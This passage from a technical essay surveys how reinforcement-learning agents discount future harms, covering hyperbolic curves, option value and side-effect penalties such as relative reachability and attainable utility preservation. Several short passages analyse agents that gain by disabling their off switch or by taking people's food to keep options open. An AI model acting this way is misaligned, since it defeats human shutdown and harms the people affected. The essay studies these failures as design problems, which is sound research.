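The committed agent refuses the shortcut if it makes its plan 20 steps away. But if it starts at the gate, it takes the shortcut and never regards this as a mistake. The designer therefore has to choose which preferences the agent commits to. The obvious choice is the preferences it has when someone switches it on, but there is no particular reason to think those are right about the harm. The agent also has to keep track of time, because its plan may require different actions in the same state at different times.

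Lattimore and Hutter describe a more extreme failure. An agent can collect a prize at any step, and the prize grows from 1/2 to 2/3 to 3/4 and so on as it waits. The agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and none to anything later. At every step it prefers the slightly larger prize one step away, so it waits forever and gets nothing. An agent could postpone repairing a leak forever in the same way if waiting one more step always made the repair slightly cheaper. Lattimore and Hutter add that serious cases seem rare in game-playing programs, even though many of them look a fixed number of moves ahead, probably because few games reward waiting like this.

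Lattimore and Hutter prove that if an agent's discount weights change only slightly from one step to the next, the agent loses little by its original standards. Rounding errors in γ therefore can't cause this kind of behaviour.

### Discounting for an unknown risk

If a reward disappears at a known constant rate λ, it survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). Weighting the reward by this probability is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). This leaves open how to discount the reward when the rate is unknown.

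Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, shows that an unknown rate can produce a hyperbola. Suppose the rate has an exponential prior with mean k, so that the probability density of λ is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low rates are then more likely than high ones. Averaging the chance of survival over all λ from 0 to infinity gives

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) · e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

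The curve flattens because rewards with a high rate of loss mostly disappear early. A reward that has lasted a long time probably has a low rate of loss, so it is likely to last a bit longer.

This depends on the rate being unknown but fixed. If λ were redrawn from the same distribution at every step, the chance of surviving each step would be constant, and discounting would be exponential again. Hyperbolic discounting therefore fits an agent that doesn't know whether its world is dangerous, but not one whose world varies randomly between dangerous and safe from step to step.

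The derivation also explains why the total is infinite. Under the prior, rates near 0, at which a reward lasts almost forever, are likely enough to make the average lifetime infinite. Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a wider family of priors, the gamma distributions, which give the weights 1/(1 + t/b)ᵃ. They prove that a must exceed 1 for the hyperbolic value to stay finite when rewards are bounded. When a is above 1, the prior's probability density falls to 0 as the rate approaches 0, so a designer can choose a by judging how plausible a near-zero risk is.

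An agent that discounts for this reason has no excuse for reversing its preferences. If it has survived for 20 steps, it has evidence that the risk is low, and it should update its estimate. With k = 1, the expected rate falls from 1 per step at the start to 1/21 after 20 steps. The chance of surviving five more steps is then

(1/26) / (1/21) = 0.81

rather than the 1/6 it was at the start. On arrival at the shortcut, the harm of 3 has a weight of 0.81 and counts as 2.4, so the agent refuses, exactly as it planned. The reversal happens only if the agent forgets that it has survived and starts again at the top of the curve.

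As with a constant factor, this reasoning applies to a harm only if the harm would disappear too.

### Consistency without a constant factor

Lattimore and Hutter identify every way of discounting that never causes reversals. They let an agent use a different list of weights at each age, with one weight for each future date. The agent's choices are time consistent in every environment if and only if, over the remaining dates, each new list is a positive multiple of the original.

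Multiplying every weight by the same number changes no rankings, so such an agent keeps to its plans. Conversely, suppose the agent's weights for two dates are in the ratio 2 to 1 today but will be 3 to 1 tomorrow. Between a reward of 2 on the first date and 5 on the second, it prefers the later reward today and the earlier one tomorrow. So, as Strotz showed, if the weights depend only on delay and the agent is to keep to its plans, every extra step must multiply the weights by the same number, γ.

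Consistency therefore allows any discount curve, as long as the weight on a reward or harm depends on its date and not on its delay from today. A hyperbolic agent can give date t the weight 1/(1 + t), whatever today's date is. The agent that updates on its survival does this, since it divides all its old weights by the same number, its chance of having survived so far.

Such an agent becomes more patient with age, like the town that averages its residents' weights. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) recommends a discount function with this property because the agent keeps to its plans while its horizon grows. But it also means that whether the agent accepts a delayed harm can depend on its age. With k = 1, the agent takes the shortcut if it finds it on date 0 or date 1, but refuses it on any later date. Restarting the agent and its clock makes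 it impatient again, and doing this often enough brings back all the behaviour that fixing the dates was meant to prevent.

A fixed lifetime is also consistent. The agent gives full weight to every step up to some date m and none to later ones. This suits an agent whose task has a deadline, but near the end it will accept any shortcut whose harm arrives after m, however large the harm.

### The lowest rate wins

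An average of discount curves with different rates eventually falls at the lowest of those rates. Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that, for this reason, the far future should be discounted at the lowest possible rate. Suppose a designer thinks discount factors of 0.9 and 0.999 are equally likely to be right. The average of the two weights falls by about 5% at the first step. After 100 steps, 0.9ᵗ has almost vanished and the average is about 0.45. From then on, the average falls by 0.1% per step, as if 0.999 were certain. The weights are then nearly identical to those in the last row of the table above, with β = 0.5.

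Even a small chance of a low discount rate greatly increases the weight of late harms. If the designer assigns a probability of 1% to a discount factor of 0.999 and 99% to a factor of 0.99, a harm 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.37% of its weight, which is 86 times as much as under 0.99 alone. This is a good argument for taking uncertainty about γ seriously, but it also makes the result depend heavily on the lowest rate the designer considers. If there is any chance that the right factor is 1, every permanent harm has an infinite total.

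### Training agents with these curves

Most learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation with a fixed γ, so hyperbolic discounting was hard to use for a long time. Fedus and colleagues found a practical approximation in 2019. They start from the identity

∫ γᵏᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + kt)

where γ runs from 0 to 1. A hyperbolic value is therefore an average of exponential values with different discount factors. Their agent uses one neural network to learn the values for a limited set of factors by standard methods, and then adds them up with suitable weights.

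They tested this in a simple environment called Pathworld, where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i has a reward of i at the end but takes i² steps, and in each episode the agent faces an unknown risk of dying at every step. When the agent's prior matched the true distribution of risks, the mean squared error of its path values was 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor they tried. If the agent's k was twice the true one, its error rose to 0.493. Most of the advantage disappeared when the true risks came from a uniform distribution with the same mean. The error was then 0.235 for the hyperbola and 0.266 for the best single factor.

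An agent that discounted hyperbolically beat a strong baseline called Rainbow on 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned the same values and chose its actions with one constant discount factor did about equally well, so the improvement seems to come from learning to predict rewards over several horizons, not from choosing actions hyperbolically.

Schultheis and colleagues criticise this method because its policy doesn't change over time. An agent that restarts the hyperbola at every step behaves much like the naive agent, even though under the derivation from unknown risk it should update its estimate of the risk. They derive a version of the Bellman equation in which value depends on time as well as the state.

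Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, turn this idea into an algorithm that also allows for attitudes to risk. Their agent is a committed one. It tracks the time and its accumulated rewards, and judges every later decision by the preferences it had at the start. It beat a version with the same hyperbolic discounting that restarts the discount curve at every step on 39 of 50 Atari games, with a median improvement of 18%. It kept a considerable advantage when the other version also tracked the time. This is reasonable evidence that inconsistency hurts learning, although they used only three training runs per game, and video game scores are weak evidence about harms.

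Replacing exponential discounting with a hyperbola can make an agent more patient or less patient. In one example from Moghimi and colleagues, an agent crosses a grid towards one of six targets, where some of the nearer ones are risky and the farthest is fairly safe. When they replace γ = 0.8 with a hyperbola with k = 1, an agent that cares only about the average reward switches from the second-nearest target to the nearest, while a very risk-averse agent switches from the fourth target to the sixth. The hyperbola falls faster than 0.8ᵗ for the first few steps and more slowly after that, so its effect depends on which delays matter to the agent. A designer who switches to a hyperbola to protect against late harms could end up with an agent that gives less weight to harms a few steps away.

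For tasks that never end, Moghimi and colleagues need the weights to have a finite total. One of their solutions is to cap the per-step discount factor at some value below 1. With k = 1 and a cap of 0.999, the curve is hyperbolic for about 1,000 steps and exponential afterwards, so the limitations of a constant factor return for harms later than that.

### A slower rate for harms

If the only concern is that harms fade too fast, a designer could discount harms more slowly than rewards. This may suit an agent that should finish its tasks quickly without ignoring what happens afterwards. With a factor of 0.9 for rewards and 0.999 for harms, a one-off harm 1,000 steps away only has to exceed about 2.7 to outweigh an immediate reward of 1. The discounted total of a permanent harm is also finite.

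Each part of this score uses a constant discount factor, so each is time consistent on its own, but their sum isn't. Suppose a shortcut gives a reward of 1 and causes a one-off harm of 0.5 100 steps later. From ten steps away, the reward counts as 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 and the harm as 0.5 × 0.999¹¹⁰ = 0.448, so the agent plans to refuse. On arrival, the reward counts as 1 and the harm as 0.452, so it takes the shortcut. Its preference switches between eight and seven steps away.

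It isn't obvious which judgement is mistaken. The agent's choice to accept when the time comes seems fine, because the benefit is larger than the harm. It refused earlier because it discounts the benefit faster than the harm while both are still in the future.

A larger mistake is possible when the agent faces the same choice again and again. Pitis gives an example in which an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play is worth 0.5 each time with a factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted sums:

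| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But at the next step the agent faces the same options with the same scores, so it plays again. It plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. If "play" means dumping waste and "work" means treating it, the agent keeps dumping waste while always planning to stop at the next step.

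Pitis's result on goals with different discount factors implies that a better way of combining the two goals can prevent this in general only if the combined preference depends on the past. He requires the preference for each goal, and the combined preference, to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and dynamic consistency. The combined preference must also be indifferent between two prospects whenever the preferences for all the goals are, and every goal must affect the combined preference.

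The proof uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the goals' values, with fixed weights. Suppose two plans are equally good for the reward goal but differ in harm. Putting the same move before both plans delays them by one step and multiplies the difference in harm by 0.999. Since nothing else differs, the combined value must also use a factor of 0.999. But for two plans that are equally good for the harm goal and differ in reward, the same argument gives a factor of 0.9, and the combined value can't use both factors.

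To avoid this contradiction, the agent multiplies the weight on each goal by that goal's discount factor after every step. In the shortcut example, both weights start at 1. When the agent arrives ten steps later, the weight on rewards is 0.349 and the weight on harms is 0.990. The weighted reward is 0.349 × 1 = 0.349 and the weighted harm is 0.990 × 0.452 = 0.448, so the agent refuses the shortcut, as planned.

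The more patient rate gradually comes to dominate here, as it does for the agent that learns from its survival. But that agent has evidence that the risk is low, while this one's weights change only because it is keeping to its original plan.

To stay consistent, the agent must become more cautious over time, as it does when penalties grow with a clock. After 100 steps, the weight on rewards is about 1/34,000 of the weight on harms. If the agent then finds a new shortcut with a reward of 1, a harm of 0.00004 is enough to deter it.

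Pitis recognises that a fully consistent agent must always follow the preferences it had at the first moment, and he suggests two compromises. One is to reset the weights every N steps. If N is 10 in the shortcut example, the agent takes a shortcut it finds in the first eight steps after a reset but refuses one it finds in the last two, which seems arbitrary.

His other suggestion, *historical discounting*, moves the weights slightly back towards their starting values at every step. Suppose they move back by 2% and we divide each goal's factor by 0.999, so that the weight on harms stays at 1. The weight on rewards then settles at about 0.17 instead of falling towards 0. For a harm 100 steps away, the agent's limit still falls a lot, from 1.1 per unit of immediate benefit at the start, but it settles at about 0.19. In Pitis's work example, the first decision-maker loses very little from small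 corrections, since the agent plays once and then works whenever the pull towards the starting weights is weak enough.

If an agent discounts rewards and harms at different rates, no choice of weights can both keep its attitude to a new shortcut constant over time and make it stick to its old plans. With a single rate, it can do both. A designer who wants two rates has to give up one of these, and it is probably better to let the agent revise minor plans than to let its caution grow without limit. For irreversible harms, which a single lapse can cause, it may be safer to make the agent keep its plans and let its caution grow.

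### Learning about harms from people's choices

Designers often don't write the reward themselves. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm observes somebody's behaviour and infers the rewards that would explain it. To do this, it must assume how the person discounts, and most such algorithms assume a constant factor.

Suppose a person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and takes the shortcut, which gives a reward of 1 now and causes a harm of 3 five steps later. An algorithm that assumes γ = 0.99 will infer that the harm is below 1/0.99⁵ = 1.05, because a larger harm would have deterred someone who discounts at that rate. An agent trained on this estimate will treat the harm as about a third of its true size, or less. If the person also says, 20 steps in advance, that they want to refuse the shortcut, only a harm above 1.05 would explain the plan and only a harm below 1.05 would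 explain the action, so the algorithm can fit both only by treating one as a mistake.

Using the right discount curve for the person doesn't fully solve the problem. Skalse and Abate consider an algorithm that infers a person's reward from their behaviour using the person's exact discount curve. They assume the person is more likely to choose actions with a higher value. The designer then gives the inferred reward to an agent with a different curve. Skalse and Abate prove that if the two curves shrink a reward by different factors over the first step, then in almost every environment whose episodes end, any true reward has an alternative that produces exactly the same behaviour in the person but different behaviour in the agent. The algorithm therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, however much data it has about the person's behaviour in that environment.

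For example, for a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, a benefit of 1 now and a harm of 2 at the next step cancel exactly, since 1 − 2/2 = 0. So we can't tell from how often this person takes a shortcut when they reach it whether the shortcut has this benefit and harm or no effects at all. But for an agent with γ = 0.99, the harmful shortcut scores 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −0.98, while the harmless one still scores 0. If the algorithm picks the harmless version, the agent has no reason to avoid the harm.

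In this example, asking the person to decide one step in advance would help. The harmful shortcut would then score 1/2 − 2/3 = −1/6, so the person would prefer to avoid it. People's plans can therefore reveal harms that their actions don't, but the designer still has to decide whether the agent should follow the plans or the actions.

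## Does discounted utility already value keeping options open?

An agent that maximises a discounted sum will sometimes turn down a profitable irreversible step, because waiting lets it decide with better information. This is probably the strongest defence of the standard model, since it needs no new discount curve or special term for irreversibility. The argument comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) showed that someone who expects to learn more about the value of a wilderness should be slower to build on it than someone who ignores that prospect.

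### Waiting to find out

Suppose an agent that manages a computer's storage can delete an old archive. Deleting it saves 12, whether the agent does so now or at the next step. At the next step the agent will learn whether the archive is worth 20 or nothing, with equal chances. With γ = 0.9, its plans score as follows:

| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Delete now | 12 | 12 |
| Keep the archive whatever the agent learns | 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 0) | 9 |
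| Wait, then keep the archive only if it is worth 20 | 0.9 × (½ × 20 + ½ × 12) | 14.4 |

The agent waits even though nobody penalised deletion or labelled it irreversible. In the Bellman equation for an optimal agent, the value of the next state is the value of the best action available there, given what the agent knows by then. If the agent deletes the archive now, it cannot use what it learns later to decide whether to keep the archive.

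The agent waits only because deletion is irreversible. If it could restore the archive by giving back the 12, it would delete now and restore later if the archive turned out to be worth 20. That plan has an expected discounted utility of 12 + 0.9 × ½ × (20 − 12) = 15.6, which is higher than that of waiting.

Replacing the uncertain value with its average is an easy mistake. The archive is worth 10 on average, while deleting it scores 12 now or 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 at the next step, so deleting now looks best. Fisher (1997) admits in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including himself, reasoned this way.

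The difference between 14.4 and 10.8 is the *quasi-option value*, which is what the information is worth to an agent that hasn't yet deleted the archive. In general it is

γ · [E(max(keep, delete)) − max(E(keep), E(delete))]

or 0.9 × (16 − 12) = 3.6 here. It is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. It also doesn't depend on risk aversion, since this agent cares only about averages.

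Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investments, and Fisher argues that the two option values are the same, but they differ in this example. Waiting beats deleting now by only 2.4, because deleting now would be better by 1.2 if the agent learned nothing. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning once we have decided to preserve something from the net value of preserving it. A designer needs the net value, 2.4, to know how much extra immediate reward would make the agent delete the archive today.

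The option value calculation above also avoids the problem of defining which losses are irreversible. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The calculation requires only information about what the agent could still do after each action.

### When the agent doesn't wait

Waiting has quasi-option value only if the agent expects to learn something. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three ingredients of this value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to gather new information. If the agent in our example expects to learn nothing new about the archive, waiting is worth at most 10.8, so the agent deletes the archive at once.

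An overconfident agent also deletes the archive. If it thinks the archive has a probability q of being worth 20, the discounted expected value of waiting is 0.9 × (12 + 8q), which exceeds the 12 from deleting now only when q is above one in six. An agent that wrongly sets q at 10% deletes the archive and never finds out that it was wrong.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if the agent learns the archive's value soon, because γ discounts the benefit of learning like any other benefit. At γ = 0.9, waiting n steps to learn the value scores 16 × 0.9ⁿ, and the agent will wait at most two steps. At γ = 0.99, it will wait up to 28. Option value therefore adds little reason to preserve something whose importance takes decades to discover, just as a constant discount factor gives little weight to late harms.

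*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but shows that it can also fail when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. An agent that adds up discounted rewards trades rewards in different periods at a fixed rate, so this exception matters mainly when the reward is a strongly curved function of some resource, such as money.

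A more serious limitation is that option value protects only what the reward includes. Suppose the archive may be worth 20 to historians, but the agent's reward includes only storage costs. Waiting then scores 10.8, and the agent deletes the archive however much it expects to learn about history. Option value also protects options that people may want closed. For example, an agent that earns rewards only while running has a reason to disable its off switch.

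The standard model can account for later tasks if the designer knows what they will be. In *Anticipatory Planning* (2023), a simulated robot has to put one block in a red region and then, in a later task, another block in a blue region. A short-sighted planner clears the red region by moving a third block to the blue one, and has to move it again for the next task. A planner that adds the expected cost of future tasks puts the third block somewhere else at a small extra cost.

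But designers often discover what they left out of a reward only after the agent has acted. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe writing a reward as a repeated process in which designers watch the agent's behaviour and correct the reward. If a factory robot has already broken an expensive machine, the correction comes too late. A standard agent treats its reward as settled, so it doesn't expect corrections and places no value on waiting for them.

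### Instructions about what remains possible

A designer could instead tell the agent to preserve certain options whether or not it expects to use them. The earlier instruction to always remain able to return to the start is one example. An agent guided by option value would be willing to lock itself in a room it never expects to leave, but this instruction rules that out.

Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal* because they concern what could happen as well as what does happen. A modal reward R◇(s, a, p) depends on the state, the action, and also the environment's transition probabilities p. For example, it could subtract 2 whenever the agent enters a state from which it can't reach the start.

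In any one environment, p is fixed, so the designer can set r(s, a) = R◇(s, a, p) and obtain an ordinary reward. The difficulty comes when the same reward has to work elsewhere. Suppose an agent starts in a corridor and earns 1 for entering a room and shutting the door behind it, minus 2 if it can't get out again. Compare going in and staying there with remaining in the corridor:

| Policy | Door opens from inside | Door locks |
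|---|---|---|
| Go in and stay | 1 | −1 |
| Remain in the corridor | 0 | 0 |

The modal reward ranks the policies differently in the two buildings. But each policy produces the same history in both, because the agent never tries the door after shutting it. An ordinary reward that depends only on where the agent is and what it does therefore gives each policy the same score in both buildings, so it cannot match both of the modal reward's rankings.

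Skalse and Abate prove that this happens with every modal reward that isn't *vacuous*. A modal reward is vacuous if some single ordinary reward matches its ranking of policies in every environment. The theorem is therefore true almost by definition, and it is mostly examples like the locked door that show why it matters.

Skalse and Abate think it is not good enough to write a different reward for each environment. The designer would have to list every state from which the agent can get back, but reinforcement learning is supposed to let an agent work in places that nobody has mapped. They also argue that modal instructions are more robust to mistakes in a simulator, because an agent that avoids states where an accident could quickly happen has some margin of safety if the real world is more dangerous than the simulation.

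They sketch, but do not test, a method for learning such tasks. Alongside its main task, the agent learns a value V₁ for getting back to the start, using a separate reward and a discount factor close to 1. It then multiplies its main reward by tanh(V₁), which is 0 when return is impossible and approaches 1 as V₁ grows. This works if the main reward is positive. But if the main reward is −1 per step, multiplying by 0 raises it to 0 and the agent gains by getting trapped, so it is safer to subtract a penalty from the reward than to multiply.

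### Penalties for lost options

Several methods calculate such a penalty from the agent's own model of what it can do, so that the designer doesn't have to list every vase it might break. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give their general form. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − β · (deviation of the new state from a baseline state)

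where β sets the strength of the penalty. They prefer this to a hard limit, which would stop a robot from making an omelette because breaking eggs is irreversible.

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it is to return to the baseline state. Its weakness is that it gives every irreversible act the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking more.

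*Relative reachability* looks at all states instead of one. Let reach(x, y) be the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps from x to y if the agent heads for y as well as it can. With γ = 1, this is the chance of ever getting there. If s is the current state and s′ the baseline, the deviation is

the average over all states y of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

Suppose a room has three vases, each intact or broken, which gives eight combinations. With γ = 1 and all the vases intact, the agent can reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only four, so the deviation is 0.5. Breaking a second vase raises the deviation to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875.

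The penalty grows with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much as the one before, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is less than twice the penalty for breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others. This could correct the problem, but the weights would have to come from the designer or from human feedback.

*Attainable utility preservation*, from Turner and colleagues, replaces states with a set of auxiliary rewards. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the discounted total the agent could earn under auxiliary reward i if it took action a and then did its best for that reward. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

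r(s, a) − λ · Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / ΣQᵢ(s, ∅)

The auxiliary rewards can be random. Breaking a machine changes how much the agent could earn under almost any reward that involves the machine, so the penalty can reflect the damage even if none of the auxiliary rewards resembles what the designer wants.

This formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its off switch gains ability compared with being shut down, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues found that versions of both methods that penalise only losses led the agent to disable the switch. The disadvantage of penalising gains is that the formula also penalises an agent for repairing a bridge when the repair lets it do more than before.

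The *future-task method* pays the agent for remaining useful. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, the agent acts as if an unknown second task will follow the current one. Each possible task i is to reach some goal state, and all goals are equally likely. The extra reward is

β · D · (average over all tasks i of E(γ^Nᵢ))

where Nᵢ is the number of steps to goal i, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. In the room with three vases, finishing with all of them intact earns nearly β, and finishing with one broken earns about half of that.

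This closely resembles Arrow and Fisher's argument. The agent keeps its options open because it expects to learn its next task later. The designer has written that expectation into the reward by hand.

An agent rewarded in this way may also interfere with other people to preserve its options. If someone is about to eat a meal, the agent has a reason to take the food away, because no later task can involve it once it is eaten. To prevent this, the method adds a hypothetical reference agent that has followed a default policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. The actual agent is rewarded for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so γ^Nᵢ becomes γ^max(Nᵢ, Nᵢ′), where Nᵢ′ is the reference agent's number of steps. Saving the food then adds no reward, because the reference agent let it be eaten and can't complete tasks that need it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that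 this removes the incentive to interfere, but only in deterministic environments.

### Compared with what?

All three methods depend on what the designer chooses as the baseline. Each of the obvious choices has a known failure:

| Baseline | The agent compares the world with | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | How things were when it began | It takes sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it |
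| Inaction | How things would be if it had never acted | It earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts the vase back so that it breaks |
| Stepwise inaction | How things would be if it had done nothing at the last step | It ignores damage that is already on its way |

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise baseline, and Krakovna and colleagues adopted a version of it for relative reachability when they revised their 2018 paper. Both methods try to catch delayed effects by simulating what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on.

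Without this simulation, attainable utility preservation can miss a large effect. Suppose people will shut an agent down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. With γ = 0.996 and an auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent is on, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, when it should be 250.

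Simulation can also underweight or miss late effects. In the revised relative reachability method, the deviation at the k-th simulated step has a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, so a permanent effect that starts after d steps counts for γᵈ of its full size. With γ = 0.99 and a delay of 1,000 steps, that is 0.004%, the same as for an equally late harm in an ordinary discounted sum. Turner and colleagues instead compare the simulations at a single later step, which can miss effects that appear after it.

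The 2020 paper gives an example of a problem that even a long simulation doesn't fix. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, the default outcome is a broken vase, so the agent has no further reason to close the door. Penalising any harm in advance has this problem, as with the leak that the agent had no reason to patch.

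For this reason, the future-task method uses a world in which the agent never acted as its baseline, and the agent closes the door. But this baseline can also lead an agent to put a rescued vase back on the belt. In a deterministic environment, the future-task method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with this baseline, so it probably has the same problem.

Closing the door and putting the vase back are hard to tell apart because both return the world to how it would have been without the agent. We want the agent to undo the side effects of its task but keep the changes the task was meant to produce. To distinguish the two, the designer has to specify something about what people value, which these methods were meant to make unnecessary.

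Doing nothing can also be a bad standard for judging an agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues mention a car on a winding road, where doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee on the seats does no damage compared with a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for it.

All of these penalties keep the discounted sum. In a known environment, the attainable-utility penalty is a number for each state and action, so the agent still maximises an ordinary discounted total. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the state must also record what that world would look like by now. With the penalty, though, the agent has to recalculate its reward for each environment, as a modal task requires. If it wrongly models the door as opening from inside, the penalty will also be wrong.

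### From grid worlds to language models

The early experiments used tiny grid worlds and are now mainly of historical interest. Turner and colleagues tested five situations, including an off switch and a crate that can get stuck in a corner. Attainable utility preservation with simulation passed all five, and needed as few as five random auxiliary rewards to pass the crate test. Relative reachability failed two, but it used the inaction baseline and penalised only losses, and Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with their own design choices. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) later reported good results for attainable utility preservation in larger worlds with a single random auxiliary reward. Exact relative reachability is impractical beyond grid worlds because it compares every pair of states.

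These methods also don't determine how much reward the agent should give up to avoid a side effect. For relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a hidden measure of good behaviour, which a designer in a new environment wouldn't have. For the future-task method, they chose the highest β that still let the agent finish its task. That makes the agent as careful as the task allows, but the resulting β doesn't measure how bad the harm is.

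Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents and adjust its strength automatically. They replace the auxiliary values Qᵢ with scores from a group of overseers, such as smaller models, and penalise actions whose scores differ from those of a cautious default action. After each step the strength changes by

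λ ← λ + η(loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of violations the designer will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05, one full violation raises λ by as much as 19 safe steps lower it. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, violation rates closely matched the targets.

This is a practical way to set λ when violations are frequent and quickly visible, but it works less well for late and irreversible harms. If a harm takes 1,000 steps to appear, the agent may repeat the action many times before λ rises. A 5% limit on the average rate of violations also counts one repairable mistake the same as one permanent disaster, unless the loss distinguishes them. An agent that can delete the archive only once has no earlier deletion to learn from, so the designer would have to set λ high enough at the start.

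## What if the badness of a harm depends on history or risk?

A discounted sum with a Markov reward assigns the same penalty to a harmful action in a given state, regardless of how much damage the agent has already done. It also doesn't reflect whether harms tend to occur together. Both features can conflict with what a designer wants, and neither has much to do with the discount rate.

### Damage that builds up

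Suppose an agent can take a shortcut across a hillside at every step. Each crossing gives a reward of 1 and loosens the soil, and the third causes a landslide with a loss of 100. Later crossings do no further damage, and the long way round always gives a reward of 0. At γ = 0.9, the best plan is to cross twice and then take the long way forever, which has a discounted return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Crossing forever has a return of 10 − 0.81 × 100 = −71.

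If the state records only that the agent is at the hillside, the designer has two rewards to choose, x for crossing and y for going round. Replacing a detour with a crossing at step t, with all other steps unchanged, changes the total by γᵗ(x − y). Each crossing therefore improves the total if x is larger than y and worsens it if x is smaller, however many crossings came before. So no choice of rewards can rank two crossings above both none and three, at any γ. Dividing the loss equally among the three crossings gives each a reward of about −32, which would make the agent avoid the two harmless ones as well.

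A damage counter solves this problem. The reward for crossing is 1 − 100 = −99 when the counter stands at 2, and 1 otherwise. We can then work backwards with the Bellman equation:

- *After the landslide*: crossing forever is worth 10.
- *Counter at 2*: crossing is worth −99 + 0.9 × 10 = −90, so the agent goes round, which is worth 0.
- *Counter at 1*: crossing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.
- *Counter at 0*: crossing is worth 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

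The agent has to see the counter too. If only the designer keeps count and supplies the right rewards, an agent that acts on the state alone can't tell the third crossing from the first. Its best policy is then to cross at random on about 0.7% of steps, which scores about 0.05, compared with 1.9 when it can see the counter.

Counters also make the problem larger. One counter with four levels multiplies the number of states by 4, and ten such independent counters multiply it by about a million. The designer has to know what to count, and an agent that learns by trial and error has to cause the landslide, at least in simulation, to find the threshold.

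### Learning about damage the agent can't see

Maass and Janzen (2026), in *Completion vs Optimality*, studied agents that have to learn about hidden damage. They simulated a bricklayer's 49-year career, in which the agent decides each year how to divide its time among seven activities and how hard to work at them. Laying blocks pays best and does the most damage to the knee. The agent doesn't observe this damage, only a pain signal that becomes informative once the damage is well advanced. Knee cartilage starts at 1 and wears away faster once it falls below 0.6. The simulation doesn't discount future rewards (γ = 1), so discounting can't explain any neglect of late harms.

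The agents learned by a common *policy-gradient* method called PPO, which repeatedly adjusts a policy towards actions that led to higher rewards. On average, their careers ended at age 27.8 instead of 65. Every test career ended because the agent broke a rule, not directly because of damage. The rule dismisses a bricklayer who has spent less than 15% of the last five years laying blocks. The state doesn't include those years, so the agent again lacked a record it needed. When Maass and Janzen let training continue past the dismissal and added a penalty for breaking the rule, careers ended even earlier, at age 24.7.

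They then fixed how the agent divided its time and let it learn only how hard to work. The agent reached 65 in all ten training runs, but in eight it worked at full effort from the first year, slowed down as the knee wore out, and finished with 0.52 of its cartilage. A planner that could see the damage and worked backwards from the last year finished with 0.79.

Within the first 1% of training, the eight runs had settled on starting at full effort. Maass and Janzen say this happens because hard work is rewarded immediately and has almost no downside while the knee is undamaged, so the first adjustments increase effort and later ones rarely reverse them. When they started the agent at low effort, four runs in ten avoided the pattern instead of two, but this difference is too small to mean much. A simulated 20-season basketball career gave similar but weaker results, with four runs in ten settling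 on the damaging pattern.

This is moderate evidence that removing discounting doesn't make an agent learn to avoid slow damage. Both careers used the same simulator and learning method. Only the planner could observe the damage, so we can't tell how much a visible counter would have helped the learners. Cartilage is also an imperfect measure of success, since one run ended with 0.85, more than the supposedly optimal planner.

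### Harms that come together

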